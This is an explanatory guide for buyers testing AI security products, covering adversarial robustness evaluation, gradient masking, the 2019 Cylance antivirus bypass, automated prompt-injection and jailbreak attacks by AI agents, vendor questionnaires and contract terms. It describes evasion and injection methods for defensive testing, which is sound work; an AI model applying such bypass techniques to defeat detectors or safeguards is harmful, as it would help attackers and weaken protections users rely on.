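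−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the model's three highest raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Suppose they are 10, 4 and 2, and any others are negligible. The loss is −6/8, or −0.75. The model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.997, which leaves the usual loss a small but usable gradient. If the maker multiplies every score by 100, all the decisions stay the same, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. An attack with the usual loss then gets nowhere. The new loss is still −0.75, because the factor of 100 cancels.

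AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than their makers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of them.

A file scanner needs a different set of attacks from AutoAttack, which makes small changes to pixel values. AutoAttack's second loss also needs more than the two classes a scanner uses, "malicious" and "harmless", and a scanner built from decision trees has no gradients to follow. The closest equivalent is a fixed set of file edits that keep programs working, tested with the same settings against every version of the scanner. As with AutoAttack, the maker should count a file as evading detection if any of the edits succeeds.

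### Writing an attack for the defence

A standard set of attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness, so the maker then needs an attack designed for this defence. Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each defence's code and asking why ordinary attacks might fail against it. Their successful attacks were simpler than the ones the makers had tried. A complicated defence often depended on one or two components, and defeating those was enough. In the faster versions of OBELISK, for example, the obvious target is the static model, because it can clear files.

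They also checked that the quantity each attack tried to increase corresponded to the attack's success. An attack on a language model and its filter fails if its text fools the filter but the model then ignores it. The tester should run each attack until it stops improving, and repeat it from several starting points. The original tests of k-Winners-Take-All stopped after 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat the attack, though repetition alone can lower measured accuracy by ten points or more.

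People find it hard to attack their own work wholeheartedly, so a company would do better to use testers who gain from breaking the defence, and to show them its full design.

### Warning signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a test has failed to measure robustness:

| Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack is getting stuck, often because the loss surface is jagged |
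| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The gradients are misleading, since extra knowledge should never make an attacker worse off |
| An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails | The attack or the test code is faulty, since the attacker could replace the whole input |
| Random changes succeed where a gradient attack found nothing | Harmful changes exist within the budget, and the gradient doesn't lead to them |
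| A larger budget doesn't increase success | The attack isn't using the extra freedom |

The third sign can be misleading for malware detectors. The attacker has to keep the malicious parts, so a monotonic detector could rightly resist any amount of added content. The equivalent check is to replace the whole file with a harmless one and confirm that the test records a "harmless" verdict.

AutoAttack's results for a k-Winners-Take-All model show the second sign. The best gradient attack left the model with 32.34% accuracy, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced this to 20.44%. AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the model's makers had reported. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with an attack designed for the method. An evaluator who sees a warning sign therefore needs to try a better attack, because the lowest accuracy found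 so far may still overstate the model's robustness.

Some tools now look for masking automatically. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a free toolkit that does this before starting the slower attacks, and reports that 92% of the toolkit's warnings were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the toolkit missed. Athalye and colleagues warn that their five signs of masking may not cover every case, so a test can be wrong even when none of them appears.

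### How far machines can do the testing

Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to break each one by cutting accuracy to less than half its normal level. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 9 of 51 from real research code (the paper also gives 6 instead of 9). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the teaching exercises and 11 of the defences from real research code.

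The agents failed mostly at the programming stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that it didn't contain. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so these counts are a poor guide to what a current one could do. The attempts cost roughly $0.50 to $4 per defence.

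By March 2026, AI agents were inventing attack methods as well as applying them. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from more than 30 existing algorithms and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. The best new algorithm, developed on smaller, unrelated models, reached 100% success against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. These attacks need full access to the model, which makers have but buyers usually don't. *Claudini* argues that makers should treat this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any defence.

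*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates testing using only the access a buyer would have. A language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, generates a possible explanation for the result and writes another. The study covered ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Progent, which restricts what an agent may do, remained largely effective. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the text it was reading recommended. A company testing a triage tool should therefore use the same loose instructions its staff give.

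These methods have been less effective against newer models. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that handwritten adaptive attacks raised the success rate only from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1, and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In October, *APEX* (2026) reported that AutoDojo barely improved on fixed attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and so left AutoDojo out of the main stress tests. But X-Teaming succeeded against a guarded agent running the same model in September, which is a reason for caution, although it was attempting jailbreaks and not prompt injection. The newer models may be more robust, or the automated attackers may be too weak to expose their vulnerabilities.

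In late 2026, automated testing is cheap enough that a maker has little excuse for skipping it. It is most informative when it finds a weakness, so a maker whose defence passes still needs skilled people to try to break it.

### A buyer's trial

A buyer usually can't see the model or its code. Comparing products fairly is still possible with only their verdicts:

1. **Get written permission.** A licence may forbid testing, and a cloud provider may ban an account that uploads many near-copies of one malicious file. The permission should name the accounts, dates and kinds of sample, and say whether the buyer may share the results. Anyone handling live malware also needs an isolated network and experience with it.

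2. **Collect harmless files from the company's own machines.** In-house tools, old installers and administrators' scripts are the files most likely to cause false alarms, and a vendor's test set won't contain them. The buyer needs a lot of them. With a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 files would show no false alarms at all 37% of the time. With 100,000 files, the buyer would expect about 100, give or take 20.

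3. **Set every product to the same false-positive rate.** Otherwise the most trigger-happy product will look the most robust. If a product has no adjustable threshold, the buyer can set the others to match its rate.

4. **Scan recent malware unaltered, and record what each product detects.** The comparison under attack should then use only the samples that all the products detected, as Li and colleagues did with their nine detectors.

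5. **Test altered versions.** A specialist should make them and check that they still work. Every product should face the same prepared set first. The specialist should then spend equal time trying to get past each one, using what its verdicts reveal.

6. **Submit some files several times.** Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised defence that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker only had to keep resubmitting the same one. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts succeed 64% of the time.

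7. **Repeat the trial after major updates.** Many products send suspicious files back to the vendor, who may have trained on the buyer's samples by then. It is worth keeping some samples unused for the next round.

The fourth step can reverse the result. Suppose product A detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files and product B detects 600. After the files are altered, A misses 180 of its 900 (20%) and B misses 60 of its 600 (10%), so B looks twice as robust. But suppose both products originally detected 580 of the files, and after alteration A misses 46 of those and B misses 58. A is then slightly better on the files both detected, and its other 134 misses are files that B had not detected even before alteration. The buyer also needs the overall totals, since A still detects 720 of the 1,000 altered files and B only 540.

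### What a clean result proves

If every attempt has the same chance p of evading a product, the probability of seeing no evasions in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a product stops all 100 altered files in a test, its true evasion rate could still be as high as 2.95%, using a 95% upper confidence bound. A single evasion in 100 attempts raises that bound to about 4.7%. With no evasions in 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no evasions.

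Small differences between products are equally weak evidence. Suppose product A lets through none of 100 altered files and product B lets through three. If the two were equally good, one product would still account for all three evasions about a quarter of the time.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and altered files often aren't. If a tester uses one tool to make 30 variants of each of ten malicious programs, the 300 results may carry little more information than ten. The upper bound for ten attempts with no successful evasions is 26%. Testing many different programs with several kinds of alteration is better than making more variants of the same few.

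Even a perfectly run trial measures only how the product handles attempts like those in the trial, and attackers don't pick their attempts at random. An attacker who evades a product 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries, and can then use the successful file against every customer. One who learns from each failure may need far fewer tries. The 2% success rate measured for fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign was probably accurate, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time.

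Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker could find. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searching for one might find it quickly.

A trial therefore gives a buyer stronger grounds for rejecting a product than for approving one. For the adaptive part of the trial, the most useful thing to record is how much effort the testers put in, such as "no evasion after ten working days and 5,000 queries by a specialist who had the product's documentation". The buyer can compare that with the effort a real attacker would be willing to make.

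## Questions to put to the vendor of an AI security product

A buyer's trial covers only the attacks that the testers think of trying. To choose good ones, the buyer has to find out how the product reaches its verdicts. For example, an ordinary detection test would have missed the weakness behind a 2019 bypass of the antivirus product CylancePROTECT.

### The Cylance bypass

Two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, got malware past CylancePROTECT by adding text from a video game to the end of each file, without having to change the malware's own code. According to SC Media, the weakness arose because Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's programs on an allow-list, perhaps to prevent false alarms. This biased the product towards treating similar files as harmless.

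The researchers reported that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. They spent about a week on the analysis, the bypass and the blog post, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. For the 384 files, SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a success rate of over 83%, and CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives about 85%. Cylance's own tests gave 50%, but even at that rate an attacker would need only a couple of tries on average.

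The researchers called this a "universal bypass", but Cylance denied that it was and said that it got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. That is a fair point if another component would have stopped the files when they ran, but the published figures don't show whether one would have.

Three days after the researchers published, Cylance announced a fix that added checks to the parser to detect tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the fix to stop the known strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for further attacks. It based this judgment on neural networks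 for other tasks and said it knew of no public evidence about files. Later research on adding harmless content to malware has mostly supported the Center's view.

CylancePROTECT could have done very well in a test on unaltered malware before the researchers published their findings. A buyer would have been much more likely to find the problem by asking whether added content could lower a malicious file's threat rating, and asking to see this tried. The vendor may not have known the answer, which is another reason to ask for a demonstration.

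### How to use the questions

The fifteen questions below are for the people who build the product, and the buyer should send them in writing before the trial. Some have precedents in the security industry, including *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021), written for F-Secure's blog. A vendor doesn't need a perfect answer to every question. "We haven't tested that" is more useful than a vague yes, and a vendor who can name the edits that still fool the product has at least looked for them.

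It also helps to ask vendors to answer in NIST's terms, so that they all mean the same thing by "evasion" or "poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of their guide in November 2026, and NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on AI agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is the safer reference for now.

### Evasion

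| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes to a file or message did you build or train the model to withstand? | A list of edits, such as added content or repacking, with the evasion rate for each and a note of what the list leaves out | "It resists adversarial attacks" | Test results for each kind of edit |
| Can harmless content lower a malicious file's score? | An account of which measurements an attacker can move, in which direction, and what limits the effect | "Our AI sees through disguises" | A live test on samples and harmless programs that the buyer picks |
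| What can overrule the model, or keep a file away from it? | Every allow-list, trusted signature, size limit and file-type check, with what each one matches | "Our allow-list is confidential" | A diagram of every route a file can take |

An allow-list entry that matches the cryptographic hash of a whole file is hard to exploit. But if an entry matches only a few strings, or the model has been trained to trust them, an attacker can copy those strings into malware to avoid detection. The vendor's answer should also cover file-type checks, since the weak point in Gmail was a small model that chose which scanner to use.

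### Poisoning

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can influence your training data and labels, and how many records could one outsider add? | The kinds of source, the limit per account, and how the vendor counts near-copies | "We learn from billions of files worldwide" | The provenance record of a training file picked at random |
| If a source turned out to be hostile, how soon could you find the affected models and replace them? | A time measured in an exercise, and how long the vendor keeps old models and data | "That has never happened to us" | A report of the latest exercise |

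Vendors often present the size of their data as a strength, and it usually is, but collecting billions of files from customers also lets a great many strangers contribute to that data. The buyer should ask for a number of records, not a percentage.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, supports asking both questions. It requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. It also recommends that organisations running AI systems be able to restore a "known good state".

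### Extraction

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does each answer reveal to a customer? | Every field in the interface, logs, error messages and mail headers, including scores and the names of matched rules | "Customers never see the model" | The complete raw output for one harmless and one malicious file |
| What could someone do with a copy of the model? | A measured evasion rate for files prepared on a copy, and the other layers those files would meet | "Our query limits make copying impossible" | A report of a test that trained a copy on verdicts alone |

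A vendor who says nobody can copy the model is probably wrong, since researchers have copied antivirus products using only the products' verdicts. The vendor should plan for a copy to exist. Query limits are still worth having in a cloud service, and ETSI gives them as an example of the controls it requires on interfaces open to customers. They don't protect a scanner that runs on the attacker's own computer, so a vendor who sells both versions should answer questions about copying separately for each.

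### Language-model components

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text from outsiders reaches the model, and what can the model do? | A list of fields and permissions, and which actions need confirmation from another system | "We tell the model to ignore instructions in files" | The permission settings, and a test with a false but plausible story in a log entry |
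| What happens when the model refuses, times out or reads only part of a file? | The item counts as unfinished and goes to a named next stage; the vendor knows how often this happens | "It hardly ever happens" | A demonstration with an oversized file and a forced timeout |
| Whose model is it, and what happens when the supplier changes it? | A named version that stays fixed until the vendor has repeated its security tests | "We always use the latest model" | The test record from the last change of model |

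The refusal question is the quickest to check and one of the most revealing. The buyer can disconnect the model during a demonstration, and the product fails if it then reports "no threat found".

Many vendors rent their language model from another company, whose changes can alter the product even if the vendor does nothing. The ETSI standard requires developers to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and a vendor should be able to show that it has done this.

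### Testing

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who last attacked the product with knowledge of its defences? | The testers' names, dates, access, working days and product version, and what they got past | "We have regular penetration tests" | The scope and findings of the report, and a call with the testers |
| At what false-positive rate, and on whose files, did you measure each detection figure? | Separate rates for harmless files, new malware and altered malware, with the dates of the samples | "99% accurate" | The counts behind each percentage |
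| What is the cheapest way you know of to get past the product? | A class of attack, its rough cost, and what the customer should run alongside the product | "We aren't aware of any" | The vendor's own list of unresolved weaknesses |

Penetration tests of a company's website and network are common and important, but they don't reveal whether added text can fool the scanner. The same caution applies to general audit reports such as SOC 2, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends independent assessments at least once a year and checking whether such reports covered AI-specific risks.

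A vendor may also say that it tested with a public toolkit. The CERT Coordination Center recommended this to developers in 2019 and named three toolkits. Such testing is still a reasonable start, but these toolkits mostly contain standard attacks, not adaptive ones.

Asking about the cheapest attack is reasonable, though it may sound hostile, because ETSI requires a similar disclosure. Developers must tell the organisations that run their systems about any AI security threats they cannot resolve. A vendor who claims to meet the standard but has no list of these threats should explain why.

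### Updates and incidents

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you test before a new model goes out, and can we go back to the old one? | A fresh attack on each major version, a staged release, and a rollback that the vendor has practised | "Continuous learning keeps you protected" | Release records for the last three versions |
| How did you handle the last bypass that an outsider reported? | A dated account of the report, the fix, the advice to customers and a later test with variations | "We fully remediated it" | The public advisory and the results of the later test |

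Cylance responded quickly, which counts in its favour, but a buyer would still have wanted to know whether text from some other program worked after the fix. A vendor that blocks only the strings in a report fixes only one example of the weakness. One of the researchers, Adi Ashkenazy, warned that attackers would easily defeat a quick block-list, and that removing the underlying bias would take new features, retraining and careful validation.

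### Following up one reply

Suppose a vendor replies, "Our model is adversarially trained and 99% accurate." The vendor and all the figures here are invented.

The buyer first asks how the vendor measured accuracy, because the figure can mean almost nothing. In a company that receives one million harmless files and 100 malicious ones a day, a scanner that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. The vendor explains that it used 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless files and made 1,000 mistakes. Of those, 400 were missed malware and 600 were false alarms. The false-positive rate was therefore

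600 / 50,000 = 1.2%,

which would give the company 12,000 false alarms a day. The buyer can accept 0.1%. With the threshold set for that rate, the vendor finds that the model detects 91% of the malware.

Next, the buyer asks what "adversarially trained" means. The vendor says that training shifted each of the model's measurements of a file by up to 5%, and that the model still detects 94% of malware when the measurements are shifted this way. The 94% figure covers only the attack the model trained on, and nobody checked which edits to real files would produce such shifts. Adding a lot of content to a file could move some measurements much further.

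The buyer therefore asks for a demonstration. A specialist takes 200 malicious files that the model detects at the new threshold and adds content from harmless programs, checking that each one still works. The model misses 70 of them, or 35%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 42%. If the 200 files are typical of the malware that the model detects, it would catch

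0.91 × 0.65 ≈ 59%

of malware altered in this way.

The vendor objects, as Cylance did, that the model is only one component. That claim should be tested too, so the specialist runs the 70 files on an isolated machine, and the product's behaviour monitor stops 50 of them. Only 20 of the original 200 files run without being stopped, so the product as a whole stops at least 0.91 × 0.90, or about 82%, of malware altered in this way. Because the monitor acts only after a program has started, the buyer should also ask what those 50 files did before they were stopped.

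The vendor could now say that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model detects 91% of malware as it arrives and about 59% after an attacker adds harmless content, and that the behaviour monitor stops about 70% of the files that this content hides from the model. This is a much better answer than "99% accurate", although it sounds worse, because a buyer can compare the figures with a rival's and decide what else to install.

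### What a vendor may keep secret

Some secrets protect customers. A vendor can fairly withhold the model's parameters, encryption keys, exact detection signatures and the details of a bypass it has not yet fixed. The signatures in the layered scanner OBELISK, for example, stopped far more attacks when they were secret. A vendor may also have promised not to name its data suppliers.

Vendors would find it hard to justify withholding other details, such as the kinds of edit used in the tests, the false-positive rate, the types of data source, the fields in each answer, what happens when a component fails, and who tested the product. Knowing that the testers added harmless content, for example, helps an attacker very little, because attackers would try that early on anyway.

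If an attacker could learn something by buying a licence, withholding it from customers mainly protects the vendor. Ashkenazy said he and his colleague chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download. The bias was in that download, where anyone could find it.

An outside assessor can check what the buyer isn't allowed to see. The assessor signs a confidentiality agreement with the vendor, studies the full design, attacks the product and gives the buyer a report that leaves out the vendor's secrets. The report should state the version tested, the assessor's access, the time spent, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and successes, and anything the vendor refused to show. The buyer also needs to know who paid for the assessment and whether the vendor could have blocked an unfavorable report.

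The March 2026 test plan from SecureIQLab (2026), a testing company, is one model for testing AI security products. The company filed it with AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for testing anti-malware products. The plan includes adversarial testing, lets vendors review and dispute results, and has sections on funding and on opting out. Allowing disputes is fair to vendors, since testers make mistakes. Buyers should check whether a vendor missing from the results opted out.

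Certificates are less informative about a particular weakness. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, lists evasion, extraction, poisoning and prompt injection among the threats considered in its AI certification. *SAFE-AI*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, helps assessors cover AI-specific threats systematically. Both make an assessor less likely to overlook a whole class of attack, but the buyer still needs the results of actual attack tests.

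### What existing questionnaires and standards leave out

Buyers can draw on existing questionnaires, standards and guidelines. Universities ask vendors to fill in the HECVAT, a questionnaire described in EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. (Since September, an executive order has required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) British and American cyber-security agencies issued joint *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023.

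| Instrument | Version or status | Main gap for a buyer of security products |
|---|---|---|
| HECVAT | 4.1.6 | A yes to its question on adversarial training doesn't establish which attacks the model withstands |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | No measure of robustness and no pass mark |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and annotated outline only, as of early December 2026 | No finished controls, and no malware-detection example |
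| Joint government guidelines | November 2023 | General principles for developers, with no test for a particular product |

HECVAT question AIML-06 is whether the vendor has built defences against manipulated inputs. HECVAT Pro's *ML Model Defense Mechanisms*, a third-party guide based on version 4.1.0, rates the question "critical" and gives it the highest weight. The guide's main example is adversarial training, which it warns companies often fail to update for new attacks. A vendor that had trained its model once, against a single weak attack, could truthfully answer yes. A question centred on one technique can also favour the wrong product, because monotonic detectors and Gmail's file-type model are protected in other ways.

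The HECVAT's AI section is conditional, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, so a buyer should check that the vendor has filled it in. Companies outside higher education need a licence from EDUCAUSE to use the HECVAT. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* recommends that vendors update their answers at least once a year, but a detector that retrains monthly could go through twelve versions between annual updates. When ETSI (2026) announced a separate specification for continuous assessment, it said that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing.

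The ETSI standard is the most useful of the four for writing a contract, but some of its provisions are only recommendations. It requires ("shall") developers to make their systems withstand adversarial attacks, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and test every system before release. It recommends ("should") that they use independent testers, share their test findings with the organisations that run the system, and repeat the security tests after a major update. A vendor can therefore meet the standard without giving the buyer any test results. The standard's scope includes systems with deep neural networks, but it doesn't mention decision trees, so a contract should state that the standard applies to the whole product.

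The NIST overlays may eventually fill some of these gaps. In its annotated outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish a draft of the first overlay for comment by its third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, but the project's page still didn't list one at the start of December. The outline's two examples are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. It proposes controls for penetration testing and fail-safe procedures but doesn't yet explain how to apply them to AI. Under the outline, organisations should deploy only models that meet their quality metrics, but each organisation chooses its own metrics. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

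The joint guidelines date from 2023 and are older than the current versions of the other three. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the European standard builds on them, so a buyer who uses the standard gains little by also requiring the guidelines. The guidelines still matter for certification, because HITRUST links its requirements to sections of them, such as the one on protecting a model continuously.

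A buyer who wants to use an existing document should probably start with the ETSI standard, change "should" to "shall" in its most important provisions, and attach the fifteen questions.

### Contract terms

The vendor's answers describe the product at the time of sale. A contract can require the vendor to keep them true.

Permission to test should last as long as the contract and cover outside assessors and retests after major updates. Both sides also need to agree on a pass mark. For example, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% on the buyer's own files, the product may miss at most 10% of the malware it previously detected once a specialist has added harmless content to it. In a single test on 200 files, a product with a true miss rate of 8% would exceed that limit by chance about one time in eight, so the contract should allow a second test on fresh files before any penalty applies.

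The contract can require advance notice of large changes, such as a new model design, a new kind of training data, a new way of using allow-lists or a different language model. Notice of every update would be impractical, because detection rules may change several times a day. ETSI recommends that developers help customers respond to model changes, for instance by giving them early access to the new version. In an emergency, the vendor should be free to release a fix first and explain it afterwards. Cylance's fix installed automatically, which protected customers sooner than a long notice period would have.

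A rollback clause should state how long the vendor keeps earlier models, who can order a rollback, and how many hours it may take. The vendor should practise a rollback at least once a year. An old model will miss new malware, so the clause should also require the vendor to keep delivering current signatures to customers who have rolled back.

The contract should define a reportable incident as well as set a deadline for reporting it. An ordinary data-breach clause may not cover a repeatable bypass, poisoned training data or a leaked key, because none of these necessarily exposes customer records. The deadline, perhaps 72 hours, should run from the first credible report rather than from the day the vendor confirms the problem, so that a slow investigation doesn't delay the warning. The Skylight researchers published without telling Cylance first, so customers needed interim advice before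 any fix existed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area that still needs clarifying, so a buyer should not assume that everyone agrees on who does what.

The clause on customer data should state which files leave the buyer's network, who can read them, how long the vendor keeps them and whether it trains on them. Sharing suspicious files improves detection for every customer, so a complete ban has a drawback. A reasonable compromise is to share programs but not documents, and to keep the buyer's test samples out of training. When the contract ends, the vendor can delete the files but can't easily remove what a model has learned from them, so the buyer has to decide whether to allow training before sending anything.

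Finally, the buyer needs a fallback detector that keeps working if the main one fails. The CERT Coordination Center recommended this after the Cylance bypass and gave as examples a web proxy or mail server that also checks files. The contract should allow the buyer to run another product alongside and should require the vendor to disclose any detection engine it licenses from someone else, since two brands may use the same one. Suppose the main product misses 35% of altered files and the fallback misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10.5% get past both, but if the fallback misses only files that the main product also misses, 30% do. The buyer can measure the overlap by running both products on the same altered files.
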